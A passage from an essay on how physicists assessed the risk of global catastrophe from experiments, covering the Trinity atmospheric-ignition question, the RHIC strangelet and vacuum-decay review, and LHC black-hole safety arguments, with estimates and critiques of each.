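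Bethe blamed Buck in his first explanation and Compton in his last, but both times he was guessing about a conversation he had not heard. He could speak with much more authority about whether the theorists at Los Alamos had ever calculated such a probability, because he was in charge of them, and his answer to that question never changed.

His printed reply to Dudley also made the broader claim that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". This is right as a statement about air, which would not have ignited however many Trinity bombs the Army set off. But a probability can also express how far someone trusts a theory, and in 1942 Compton had good reason to be less than certain of the answer. If he did choose three in a million, he may have meant it as a personal judgement of how much doubt he would accept. In that case, no calculation could have shown that the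 real doubt was "slightly less".

### One in three million

Three in a million is about one in 333,000. In 2015, Horgan gave Buck's figure as "slightly less" than one in three million, which is one-ninth as large, and he repeated it in his 2023 version. He also wrote that Compton had approved the test after calculating the odds. Buck had written about the project as a whole and did not say that Compton had calculated anything.

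In May 2025 the Guardian repeated the error in a report on a proposal that AI companies should calculate the risk of losing control of their systems. The report's wording, preserved in News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, is close enough to Horgan's article to suggest that the error came from there. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* then repeated the error from the Guardian.

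Another version, older or at least separate, appears in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, where the historian James Hershberg puts the odds at 3 in 10 million and says that the physicists decided they could take the risk. Both misquotations give a smaller chance than Buck did and present Compton's supposed limit as a calculated result.

### Fermi's bets and Conant's flash

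Shortly before the test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Bethe said Fermi did not believe this could happen and wanted to relieve the tension. Wellerstein reports that people took the offer as a joke.

Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner in the early 1960s who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, took it more seriously. In an interview with The Real News Network, he said that Fermi had gone over the calculations repeatedly and still worried that the physicists had missed some effect. According to Ellsberg, Fermi put the chance of this at about 10 per cent, which is more than 30,000 times Buck's figure.

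The evidence for the 10 per cent figure is thin. In *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), Ellsberg, who was a schoolboy in 1945, refers to a remark that Fermi made on the day of the test. He does not say who heard it, and he concedes that no record survives of the odds Fermi offered or of who accepted them. Bethe worked with Fermi, but he too was describing another man's beliefs, and he had wanted the subject closed for years. Thinking that a calculation has a 10 per cent chance of missing something is also different from thinking that the Earth has a 10 per cent chance of burning, because most of the effects that physicists overlook would not ignite the air.

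At least one other physicist had the worry that Ellsberg ascribes to Fermi. Emilio Segrè, a future Nobel laureate, recalled asking his colleagues at the time whether they were absolutely sure that the air would not catch fire, and they said they were. He knew they had made every calculation they could think of, but he remained worried because, as he says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's recording, he was "enough of a physicist" to know that something undreamed of can still happen. Segrè never suggested that he had found a mistake, and he gave no odds.

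James Conant, the president of Harvard, who helped oversee the project from Washington, also watched the explosion. The flash was much longer and brighter than he had expected. In his account, which the Nuclear Secrecy Blog quotes, his instant reaction was that something had gone wrong and the atmosphere had ignited, a possibility he said people had "once discussed" and had joked about a few minutes earlier. His first reaction reveals little about the odds he would have given the day before, but his account shows that the idea was still circulating at the test site three years after Bethe's calculation, and that a senior official had heard of it. Bethe told Horgan that atmospheric ignition never crossed his mind that morning. He was worried that the initiator, a part of the bomb he had helped design, would fail.

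### Second thoughts after the test

Teller's letter to Fermi is the closest thing to a contemporary statement about the risk at Trinity. Answering likely questions about the hydrogen bomb, he wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" of it igniting the atmosphere. He thought the risks had been greater at the first test because the physicists were then making "longer extrapolations from known facts".

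Wellerstein warns that Teller had a reason to exaggerate, because he was promoting a much larger bomb and could claim more progress since Trinity if that test had been more uncertain. Teller's assurance about the hydrogen bomb also deserves some skepticism, since the report he signed about ten months later contained doubts on its last page. But he had no need to invent the earlier extrapolations, because nobody had yet measured the nitrogen cross section.

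In his March 1946 article, Bethe publicly denied that much extrapolation was involved. He argued that nuclei in the air or water around a bomb would have less energy than those in ordinary laboratory experiments, so physicists were extending a well-tested theory to lower energies, which is safer than extending it to higher ones. He and Teller may have been asking different questions, Bethe about real bombs and Teller about much hotter air, for which nobody had data.

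Bethe's early statements were also less absolute than his later ones. He told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", Time reported. In the 1946 article he called the bombs safe "by enormous margins", but allowed that some scientists might see a remote chance that the theory itself was wrong. He used the word "impossible" only later. Readers who use his statements from 1975 or 1991 as evidence of what physicists thought in 1945 have to allow for what he had since learned from measurements and bomb tests.

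One of the people pressing Bethe in 1946 was Percy Bridgman, who won that year's Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on high pressures. Bridgman wrote to him to object to the Navy's plan to explode a bomb under water. He admitted he was no expert in nuclear physics, but argued that nobody has enough imagination to foresee what will happen "when we push far into new territory", and that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. Though he did not really expect the sea to burn, he feared that if the public later learned how flimsy the safety argument had been, it might turn against science and suppress it.

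Norris Bradbury, who had succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, forwarded the letter on 13 March to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Bethe's article came out two days later and mentioned recent letters from many scientists. Wellerstein wonders whether Bridgman's protest also prompted the August report. The timing fits, but he has found nothing to confirm it. If it did, an outsider's complaint led the physicists to write out in full, a year after the test, the argument they had relied on to go ahead with it.

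The project's own secret history, also written after the war, has a similar mix of confidence and slight unease. It states that "science and common sense" had assured that igniting the atmosphere was impossible, but adds that a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the Earth remained.

### What Washington knew

In his most serious charge, Ellsberg told Wiblin and Harris that there is no evidence that President Truman, or anyone else at a high level in Washington, learned before the test that there was a real chance of disaster, however small. He also pointed out that Germany had surrendered in May. Compton had weighed the danger against Nazi slavery, which was no longer a threat by July.

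The claim rests on the lack of any mention in the records, which is weaker evidence than a document showing that someone withheld the information. Officials may have discussed it without writing anything down. Conant's account shows that at least one senior figure in Washington knew the question had come up, though he may have believed that the theorists had settled it. A copy of Teller's letter, with its remark about the greater risk at Trinity, also ended up in the government's files on the bomb, but Teller wrote it after the test. Ellsberg is therefore probably right about Truman, but it is less clear that he is right about everyone else.

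How much the silence matters depends on what the scientists believed. If most of them agreed with Bethe, they would not have briefed the president on a danger they had ruled out. If Fermi really thought the chance was 10 per cent, keeping it from the president was indefensible. In the comment that Horgan reproduces, Wellerstein does not accept Ellsberg's whole argument but thinks it shows that physicists in 1945 could not dismiss the question as easily as Bethe later did.

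Ellsberg contrasts the Americans with Hitler, whose armaments minister, Albert Speer, did raise such a danger with him in 1942. The comparison is loose, because in the passage from Speer's memoirs that Inside Science quotes, Speer had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether nuclear fission could be kept under control or might continue as a chain reaction, not whether fusion could spread through the air. Ellsberg believes this fear helped dissuade Hitler from pursuing the bomb, but Nautilus attributes Germany's decision to its scientists' doubts that they could finish one in time to affect the war.

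The recollections of the American decision agree most closely that a few theorists did the work and others took their word for it. Segrè asked and received an answer. If Bethe is right, Compton never saw the calculations, although later accounts credit him with approving the test on the strength of them. None of these witnesses describes a meeting at which someone set a limit, compared the risk with it and gave permission to go ahead. Only Buck's two sentences, published fourteen years after the test, describe that procedure.

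## Cosmic rays as evidence: the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider review

In March 1999 *Scientific American* ran an article about the collider that Brookhaven was about to start, and alarmed readers wrote in. Smith (1999) copied the magazine's July letters to a physics mailing list in *Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?*. Michael Cogill, a reader in British Columbia, worried that physicists might irreversibly alter the underlying nature of things. Walter Wagner, who later sued to stop the LHC, asked about black holes. His calculations indicated that the collider had too little energy to make one, but he admitted that they might be wrong.

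Frank Wilczek answered for the magazine. He dismissed black holes because gravity in the collisions would be far too weak, but he raised a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that neither reader had mentioned, which was that the collider would make strangelets. He compared the fear about them to ice-nine, a substance in a Kurt Vonnegut novel that freezes any water it touches, but he thought a disaster implausible because strangelets would start out tiny and were "not aggressive". Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, points out the irony that Wilczek started a new fear while trying to calm an existing one. According to Physics World, by 18 July the Sunday Times was reporting on both fears and on a committee that Brookhaven had set up to look into them. John Marburger, the laboratory's director, had put Wilczek on the committee.

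Wilczek's reply also used the cosmic-ray argument, pointing to collisions in the Earth's atmosphere. That comparison does not work for strangelets because air consists of light nuclei, while the collider smashes together gold nuclei with 197 protons and neutrons each. The committee therefore had to find places in nature where heavy nuclei hit other heavy nuclei.

The review assessed the black hole risk by calculation, without needing cosmic-ray evidence. The reviewers compared the mass in a collision with the radius of the region containing it, using the ratio 2*GM*/*Rc*², which reaches 1 when a black hole forms. Even with generous assumptions, they got 10⁻²². The mass and radius they state give about 3 × 10⁻³³, so they seem to have made an arithmetic mistake that understated their safety margin by a factor of more than a billion. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific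 Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) gives a black hole radius for these collisions that agrees with the smaller number.

### Four conditions for a dangerous strangelet

The reviewers began their assessment of strangelets with theory. For a disaster to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk without the pressure inside a star to hold it together. Lumps small enough for a collision to make would have to be negatively charged and last long enough to come to rest, and a collision would have to make one.

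Strange matter might be stable because two quarks of the same type cannot occupy the same state, so when many up and down quarks crowd together, some must take high-energy states. Turning some of them into strange quarks opens up new low-energy states, which might reduce the total energy even though strange quarks are heavier. The survival of ordinary nuclei is not evidence against stable strange matter, because many of their quarks would have to turn strange at once before the change released any energy. Jaffe and colleagues still thought strange matter was unlikely to be stable, because the forces between its quarks are repulsive on average and the researchers' models produced stable strange matter only if they lowered one parameter below its usual value. Experimenters had also looked for strangelets in ordinary materials, where they would resemble extremely heavy isotopes of familiar elements,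 and had found none.

Surface energy also makes small lumps less stable, just as it makes light nuclei less stable than iron. The reviewers thought a strangelet with fewer than about 10 to 30 baryons (protons, neutrons and other groups of three quarks) was unlikely to be stable. Modeling studies that the reviewers called crude suggested that some lumps with up to about 100 baryons might last for a while, but not long enough to be dangerous.

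The argument about charge is better. An up quark has a charge of +⅔, and down and strange quarks have −⅓ each, so equal numbers of all three cancel out. Because strange quarks are heavier, strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them, which leaves it positive. Stronger forces between the quarks could reverse this, since strange quarks repel their neighbours less, but the same forces would push the matter apart. So adjusting a model to make the charge negative also makes the matter less likely to be stable. Later in 2000, Wong's *The Safety of Strangelets* reported a calculation by Jes Madsen of the University of Aarhus in which medium-sized strangelets had to be positive. Madsen found that lighter ones would be extremely unstable and heavier ones hard to make.

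The reviewers relied most on the difficulty of making a strangelet at all. They compared it to producing an ice cube in a furnace, because strangelets are cold and dense while the debris of a gold collision is more than a trillion degrees hot. In experiments at an older Brookhaven accelerator, each baryon added to a clump of debris had made the clump about fifty times rarer, and each strange quark made it rarer by an estimated further factor of five. A strangelet with 20 baryons and a charge of −1 needs 22 strange quarks, so the reviewers estimated that one would appear in about 10⁴⁶ collisions. The collider would make 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in its planned ten years, so the probability of producing one was 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

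This estimate is based on a theory, unlike the bounds from counting cosmic rays. It errs toward overstating the chance of a strangelet in one way, because it assumes that every clump with the right ingredients becomes one. But it also extends a measured trend far beyond the measurements. Earlier searches found no strangelets in up to about a billion collisions, which is too few to confirm a probability anywhere near as low as one in 10⁴⁶. Strangelets would form more often under one proposed mechanism, in which the hot debris sheds other particles and leaves an excess of strange quarks behind. That mechanism requires the debris to cool by slow evaporation, but earlier experiments indicated that it expands rapidly.

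Jaffe and colleagues wrote that the collider would be dangerous only if several independent theoretical arguments were all wrong. The physicist Calogero (2001), in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, doubted that the arguments were independent. A strangelet of 300 or 400 baryons would contain around a thousand quarks, and nobody can reliably calculate how so many behave together. An unexpected collective effect could simultaneously change how stable strangelets are, what charge they carry and how easily they form. He therefore objected to multiplying together the small probabilities that each argument was wrong.

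### Counting collisions for vacuum decay

For vacuum decay, the reviewers did rely on cosmic rays. Hut and Rees (1983), in *How stable is our vacuum?*, had already asked whether future accelerators might trigger it. They counted cosmic-ray collisions in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now. A bubble of new vacuum that started anywhere in this region would already have reached us. They found about 10⁵ collisions with energies of at least 10¹¹ GeV (a GeV is a billion electronvolts), compared with 200 GeV for a pair of protons colliding in Brookhaven's gold beams.

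These were collisions between single particles, so they did not settle whether two large nuclei might do something that two protons could not. The reviewers credited both men with the count for heavy nuclei, but Hut explains in *Vacuum Stability* that he extended it to them himself. He presented the extended count at a 1983 conference at Brookhaven, long before the public controversy.

The count of 10⁴⁷ behind the bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ is for iron, which is much more common in cosmic rays than gold. The reviewers took very heavy nuclei to be about 10⁻⁵ as abundant as iron. Two of them have to meet, so this factor applies twice and reduces the count to about 10³⁷:

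2 × 10¹¹ ÷ 10³⁷ = 2 × 10⁻²⁶

Nobody had measured gold cosmic rays at the relevant energies, so the reviewers assumed that the rays' abundance followed the same pattern as at lower energies. Even if gold were a thousand times rarer than they thought, the bound would still be as low as 2 × 10⁻²⁰.

The argument is also robust because it does not depend on what happens to the debris. A bubble started by a cosmic-ray collision would spread however fast the particles were moving, and would not need to land on anything. However, the count relies on our survival as ordinary evidence, even though nobody would be alive to do the counting in a region that a bubble had crossed.

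Later measurements have made the danger less hypothetical. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, reports that the best current mass values for the Higgs boson and the top quark suggest that our vacuum is metastable, although within the uncertainties it could be stable. He calculates that triggering its decay would take about a thousand Higgs bosons in one tiny region. If the barrier to decay lies where current measurements suggest, their combined energy would be some 500 joules, about 80 million times the energy of a gold collision at Brookhaven. Two colliding particles could in principle produce that many Higgs bosons in so small a region, but this is about as unlikely as the vacuum decaying by itself. If he is right, the uneventful cosmic-ray record shows only that collisions of this kind do not trigger vacuum decay, not that the vacuum is stable.

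Strumia also thinks previous authors greatly underestimated the number of natural collisions, because cosmic rays are more concentrated near the objects that accelerate them. He found no place where many particles would have collided at once at the energies required. He speculates about future machines that could produce such collisions, whose safety could not be inferred from cosmic rays.

### What the Moon can show

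A dangerous strangelet would destroy only the body in which it came to rest, so the reviewers needed a body whose destruction people would have noticed. They chose the Moon, which has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays.

Physicists had used the Moon in this way before. In January 1978 a committee met for a day and a half in Berkeley to consider whether the Bevalac, an accelerator there, might create a superdense form of matter that would consume its surroundings. In a one-page memo, which Kapusta reprints, the committee noted that cosmic rays of similar energy had struck the Moon for billions of years without causing this. The comparison suited the Bevalac because it fired its beam at a stationary target, much as cosmic rays strike the Moon. It fit Brookhaven's new machine less well, because two beams would collide head-on there.

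Jaffe and colleagues assumed that 1.2 per cent of the atoms in lunar soil are iron, based on the lowest measurement from six Apollo landing sites. Iron nuclei from space hit iron nuclei on the Moon about 6 × 10¹⁰ times a second at energies above 10 GeV per proton or neutron. Over five billion years that makes about 10²⁸ collisions. The older Brookhaven accelerator worked at this energy, and the reviewers thought this energy was more favourable for making strangelets than the new collider's.

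Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found the weakness in this argument. Suppose a collision makes strangelets only at its centre, moving no faster than the colliding pair as a whole. Such a strangelet would be nearly at rest at Brookhaven, but after a collision of the same energy on the Moon it would move at almost the speed of light. Nuclear matter is not held together very strongly, so the first nucleus it hit at that speed would probably break it up.

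According to a formula in the Brookhaven review, a strangelet's chance of stopping intact in lunar soil falls steeply as its speed rises. A strangelet with 20 baryons and a charge of −1 has about a one in six chance if it enters the soil at a tenth of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the chance is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. At the speed Dar and colleagues had in mind, it is around 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰, so even 10²⁸ collisions on the Moon would provide no evidence of safety.

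The reviewers considered this case bizarre. A strangelet needs a great many baryons, and these are most plentiful in the fragments of the original nuclei, which largely keep the motion they had before the collision. On the Moon the fragments of the struck nucleus would be almost at rest, so some strangelets should be slow enough to survive there. The reviewers modelled a range of possible speeds and chose a pessimistic figure, in which only one lunar strangelet in a million counts as evidence. The 10²⁸ iron collisions then count as 10²², and dividing the collider's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by this number gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹. They repeated the calculation for collisions more like the collider's, with "gold" standing for all very heavy nuclei:

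| Collisions on the Moon | Number in five billion years | Upper bound on disaster over the collider's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, older accelerator's energy | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, older accelerator's energy | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, new collider's energy | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, new collider's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 1 |

An upper bound of 1 is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. Lunar collisions that more closely resemble the experiment are rarer, so they give weaker bounds. The collider would collide gold with gold, and the Moon has too little gold to give a useful limit for such collisions.

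Adrian Kent (2000) argues in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the lunar bounds fail without any bizarre assumption about speed if iron is simply a poor substitute for gold. Calogero describes how this could happen if strangelets are stable only above about 300 baryons, as they might be. Two gold nuclei have 394 baryons between them, which is enough. Two iron nuclei have 112, and a gold and an iron nucleus have 253, so the Moon could undergo such collisions forever without producing a stable strangelet.

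### From head-on collisions to supernovae

Dar and two colleagues, all theorists at CERN, considered cosmic rays that occasionally hit each other in interstellar space, instead of those that hit the Moon. A few of these collisions are almost head-on, between nuclei of almost equal energy. Any strangelet that forms at the centre of such a collision is slow, as it would be at Brookhaven. They counted only collisions between nuclei as heavy as lead or gold, at Brookhaven's energy or above, that would leave a strangelet moving at less than a tenth of the speed of light.

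At that speed, they argued, a strangelet would survive collisions with the thin hydrogen between the stars. The galaxy's magnetic field would keep it from travelling far, and the hydrogen would stop it within a few million years. When the surrounding gas collapsed to form a star, the strangelet would fall in with it and begin to convert the star into strange matter. This would release about 10⁵³ ergs, a hundred times the energy that an ordinary supernova releases as light and motion, so astronomers would notice.

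Let *p* be the probability that one gold collision at Brookhaven makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. The calculation then has four steps:

- In ten billion years, cosmic-ray collisions would leave about 10⁻⁴¹*p* strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy.
- A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so it would collect about 10¹⁶*p* strangelets.
- A galaxy has about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars. If strangelets destroyed them at a steady rate over ten billion years, there would be about 2.5 × 10¹⁶*p* explosions a year.
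- Astronomers see about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and they could not have overlooked an extra kind half as common. The strangelet explosions must therefore number fewer than 2.5 per thousand years, which means that *p* is below 10⁻¹⁹.

The collider would make about 2 × 10¹⁰ gold collisions a year, which gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹, or one in 500 million, on the probability of disaster in each year of running.

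A strangelet might also convert a star into strange matter too slowly to cause an explosion. Dar and colleagues estimated that the conversion would take about 130 years, but they did not rely on this estimate. If it took much longer, many stars would be converting at any one time, and their extra light would outshine the galaxy's normal stars unless *p* were again below about 10⁻¹⁹. On their most pessimistic assumption about timing, the bound becomes a hundred times weaker, at one in five million a year.

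They also applied the method to the heavy-ion experiment planned for the LHC, where each nucleus would have about thirty times as much energy. Such collisions are much rarer in nature, which shrinks the safety margin by a factor of about 50,000 and would raise the annual bound to about one in 10,000. The bound rises only because there are fewer natural collisions to count. Dar and colleagues advised whoever assessed that machine to rely more on theory, for example by using iron collisions as a substitute for lead collisions, which would improve the margin by a factor of about 10¹¹.

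### Ways around the supernova bound

A strangelet made in space has to last millions of years before a star forms around it, whereas one made at Brookhaven would need only about a ten-millionth of a second to come to rest in the surrounding material. If strangelets typically lived for a second, those made in space would decay harmlessly but those made at the collider could still start to grow, so the survival of stars would not be evidence that the collider was safe. The reviewers added this possibility to their revised report and thanked Kent and Wagner for correspondence about it. They thought it contrived because a ten-millionth of a second was already near the top of their lifetime estimates for strangelets that decay in this way.

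Kent considered the break-up speed a weaker point. Dar and colleagues assumed that a strangelet is about as tough as an ordinary nucleus and so survives at speeds below a tenth of the speed of light. Their bound depends on the cube of this speed, so if strangelets survived only below a hundredth of the speed of light, the bound would be a thousand times weaker, at one in 500,000 a year.

He also raised two possibilities for a strangelet that spends millions of years absorbing hydrogen. It might turn into something harmless, even if it would have grown among the heavier nuclei around a collider. Or the particles it gave off might accelerate it again, enough for its next collision to break it apart. Dar and colleagues had themselves considered a strangelet that stops growing at about the mass of the Earth, which would destroy the planet but remain hidden inside a star. They calculated that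 this would require the constants of physics to be tuned to about one part in 10⁴⁹.

The supernova argument covers one case that the Moon's survival cannot, a positive strangelet inside a star. Jaffe and colleagues said that a positive strangelet would pose no hazard, but Kent pointed out that the pressure inside the Sun would overcome its repulsion of other nuclei. He considered the risk small because a positive strangelet could get there only if people took it, for instance in a spacecraft with parts reused from a particle detector. Positive strangelets made in space would also end up in stars, and they too should cause explosions that astronomers have not seen.

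### What the natural experiments add

The reviewers conceded that, on worst-case assumptions, no purely empirical limit on dangerous strangelets was completely satisfactory. In their first version, quoted in Physics Today, they had ruled out every disaster on the basis of "existing empirical evidence, compelling theoretical arguments, or both." In the revised version, they relied on theory for strangelets and treated the cosmic rays as additional support. They argued that the assumptions needed to invalidate the empirical limits would not make the collider any more likely to produce a strangelet.

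They were right about this, but it does not fully answer their critics. People had turned to cosmic rays because the theory was incomplete, and Dar and colleagues wrote that the tools then available could not settle whether a strangelet could form and survive at Brookhaven. Jaffe and colleagues trusted such theory only where it left a margin of many orders of magnitude. Their production estimate has that margin, but their arguments about stability and size do not, and their argument about charge, though good, is not quantified.

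Kent's objection applies to every figure in the dispute, because each bound depends on assumptions as well as data. The bound of 2 × 10⁻¹¹, for example, depends on the assumption that iron behaves like gold. Someone who gives that assumption a 1 per cent chance of being wrong cannot use the bound to show that the risk is below 1 per cent, although the theoretical arguments may still show it. Kent did not claim that the collider was dangerous, and he said that the loopholes he had identified did not affect the theoretical arguments.

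The lunar and stellar arguments are stronger together than either is alone, because they have different weaknesses. The stellar argument does not cover strangelets that decay within a second, but the lunar argument does, because a slow one would have as much time to start growing on the Moon as at Brookhaven. The stellar argument in turn covers strangelets that form only at the centre of a collision, or only from gold, which the lunar argument misses. To be dangerous and leave no trace in either place, strangelets would need an unlucky combination of properties. This is a good reason to worry less, but it does not justify multiplying the two bounds. Calogero compares this kind of mistake to estimating the chance of drawing a black ball from a box that holds one black ball and one white. Theory and the record of past draws each give one half, and multiplying them would give the wrong answer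 of one quarter.

Johnson reports that the collider was still running in its fifteenth year, after upgrades that greatly increased the number of collisions, and that it had begun to use copper and uranium nuclei. Brookhaven had made no new safety assessment. The cosmic-ray bounds all rise in proportion to the number of collisions, so the lifetime figures from 2000 are out of date. This hardly matters for vacuum decay, because even a thousandfold increase would leave the bound for gold at 2 × 10⁻²³, but the supernova bound has a much smaller safety margin.

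Calogero thought that natural experiments, unlike calculations about strangelets, could rule out dangers nobody has thought of. As an example, he invented a more tightly bound arrangement of ordinary protons and neutrons that might spread from nucleus to nucleus. Proving that strangelets were harmless would not show whether this matter was dangerous. If it formed in collisions like those on the Moon and survived there, the Moon's existence would be evidence against the danger, and nobody would have to work out the matter's properties. But the argument still assumes that the matter could survive there, and nobody can check that assumption for a danger that hasn't been described.

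## Layered arguments: black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The Brookhaven reviewers dismissed black holes with one rough calculation. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts that they saw no point in refining it and called a dangerous accelerator "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Even Calogero, who distrusted much of what physicists said about strangelets, agreed that simple estimates ruled out black holes. Two years after the Brookhaven review, theorists worked out that the LHC, already under construction, might make a black hole every second.

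This reversal happened because the reviewers had assumed, as almost anyone would, that space has three dimensions. The arithmetic slip in the 1999 calculation played no part in it.

### Gravity with extra dimensions

Gravity weakens with distance because it spreads out. In three dimensions it spreads over a sphere, whose area grows with the square of the radius, so the force falls as 1/*r*². If space had *n* extra dimensions, each curled up to a size *R*, gravity would spread into those as well over short distances:

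*F* ∝ 1/*r*²⁺ⁿ when *r* is much smaller than *R*

*F* ∝ 1/*r*² when *r* is much larger than *R*

The weak gravity of everyday life is the second kind. Two particles much closer together than *R* would attract each other with the first kind, which strengthens far faster as they approach. At the distances the LHC probes, around 10⁻¹⁹ metres, this gravity could be strong enough for two colliding quarks to form a black hole. The hole would weigh at most about 15,000 times as much as a proton and be thousands of times smaller than a proton.

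The value of *R* needed for gravity to become strong at just this point depends on the number of extra dimensions. It is about half a millimetre for two, 4 nanometres for three, a hundredth of a nanometre (smaller than an atom) for four, and the size of a nucleus for seven. A single extra dimension would have to be so large that people would have noticed it, unless space is also strongly curved, or "warped", in that direction.

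In 2001, Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Scott Thomas published a paper on black holes at the LHC, and Savas Dimopoulos of Stanford and Greg Landsberg of Brown published another. None of the four claimed that extra dimensions exist. But physicists could no longer use the 1999 calculation to rule out black holes without first ruling out extra dimensions, which nobody could do.

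### One argument in 2003

CERN's 2003 safety report accepted the new theory. According to *The Black Hole Case*, the report conceded that black holes "will be produced" if the theory is right, but said they would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. On this basis it found no conceivable risk. CERN presented the panel that wrote the report as independent, although one of its six members worked at CERN.

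Nobody had observed Hawking radiation, so the whole safety case rested on an untested prediction. In the same year, the mathematician Adam Helfer argued that the prediction relied on dubious assumptions and that physicists should take seriously the possibility of small black holes that don't radiate. In 2004 William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, and Ralf Schützhold wrote that it remained an open question whether real black holes radiate. Walter Wagner, an opponent of the LHC, used their paper against CERN.

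They doubted the step in Hawking's calculation that traces the escaping radiation back to waves close to the hole, where the wavelengths become so short that known physics no longer applies. Unruh thought the derivation was bad but the conclusion almost certainly right. He told the *New York Times* that physics would "really, really have to be weird" for black holes not to evaporate. So the 2003 argument was probably sound, but the report offered no other argument in case it failed.

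### Decay and electric charge

In 2007 Giddings began working with Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN theorist and member of the laboratory's new safety group, to answer the questions that his own 2001 paper had raised. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, built their case in three layers. They first argued that microscopic black holes decay. They then assumed that the black holes do not decay, and argued that an electric charge would make them harmless. Finally, they assumed that the black holes have no charge either.

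They conceded that parts of Hawking's original derivation rest on assumptions that seem to be false, and did not defend it. Other physicists had reached the same result by methods that avoid the suspect waves. One group of models replaces light with sound in a flowing fluid, where the short-distance physics is known, and an equivalent of Hawking radiation still appears. A more general argument would hold even if Hawking's calculation were wrong. In quantum mechanics, a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law forbids it. An electron is stable because no lighter particle can carry away its charge. Ordinary particles could carry away every conserved quantity of a black hole made from two quarks, so it should decay, probably within about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

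The next argument assumes that the holes never decay. Most would start out charged, because quarks have electric charge. A charged particle passing through rock loses energy at a rate that depends on its charge and speed, whatever it is made of, and physicists have measured this rate for muons, which are heavier relatives of electrons. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop a black hole with a single unit of charge and a mass of up to about 7 TeV. (A TeV is 10¹² electronvolts, a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass; the LHC's design energy is 14 TeV per collision.) The Sun would stop charged holes with masses well above 100 TeV.

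If the LHC could make charged stable black holes, cosmic rays would already have made many of them. Ellis and colleagues estimate that over 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have struck the Earth, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun, with 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, has undergone the equivalent of about a billion. If all cosmic rays at these energies were iron nuclei, the counts would fall by a factor of about 56, because each nucleus shares its energy among that many protons and neutrons. Even then, charged stable black holes would have accumulated in the Earth and the Sun for billions of years without any visible effect.

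This argument fails if the holes lose their charge. They could do so by the Schwinger mechanism, in which an intense electric field creates pairs of particles and the hole absorbs the member of each pair whose charge is opposite to its own. The mechanism relies on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which a hole discharges but does not evaporate, though they could not quite exclude one. The discharge takes place entirely outside the horizon, the surface from which nothing returns, while Hawking radiation involves both sides. If physicists have misunderstood the horizon, holes might discharge without evaporating.

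Ellis and colleagues add that a black hole crossing the Earth would absorb protons more readily than electrons, and so would become positively charged even if it began neutral. This is less certain than they make it sound. Giddings and Mangano point out that a positively charged hole would also attract more electrons, and they assumed in their growth calculations that the hole stays neutral.

### How fast a trapped black hole would grow

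A stable, neutral black hole interacts only through gravity. One made by a cosmic ray would pass through the Earth with about one collision, and the Sun could not stop it either. Most of those made at the LHC would also leave, because they would exceed the Earth's escape velocity of 11 kilometres per second, but a few might be slow enough to stay. The Earth's survival is therefore no evidence that a trapped black hole would be harmless, so Giddings and Mangano had to calculate what one would do.

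A hole that moves through matter of density *ρ* at speed *v* sweeps out a tube and consumes what is in it, so its mass *M* grows at the rate

d*M*/d*t* = π*r*²*ρv*

where *r* is the capture radius, the distance from which it can pull matter in. If a new hole could absorb only what it hit directly, it would gain something like one proton a minute and would not reach a gram in the lifetime of the universe. The danger comes from its longer reach. Electrical forces hold each nucleus in rock in place, rather like springs, and the capture radius is the distance at which the hole's gravity overcomes them. Once this radius is larger than an atom, whole atoms fall in together. Giddings and Mangano then treated the rock as a fluid without friction, whose inflow is limited mainly by the speed of sound. They ignored the strength of the rock, because this would slow the growth and they wanted the fastest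 growth that physics allows.

The outcome depends on the crossover distance at which gravity changes from the steep law to the ordinary one, which is five or six times *R*. Once a hole's reach extends beyond the crossover, it has to grow by ordinary gravity, which is extremely weak. With four or more extra dimensions, the crossover comes before the hole can reach much beyond a single atom. The hole would take hundreds of billions of years to grow to a capture radius of one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), and would then weigh 100,000 tonnes. It would release at most about 300 kilowatts.

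Once a hole grows under ordinary gravity, the time it needs to consume the Earth is inversely proportional to its capture radius at the start of this phase. By the two authors' formula, a hole that starts the phase at one ångström needs about 600 billion years, and one that starts at 200 ångströms needs about 3 billion. Growing to 200 ångströms can take about another 3 billion years. The Sun has roughly five billion years left, so if the phase starts below about 200 ångströms, the Sun will die before a black hole can consume the Earth.

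| Extra dimensions | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Longest time to consume a dense star |
|---|---|---|
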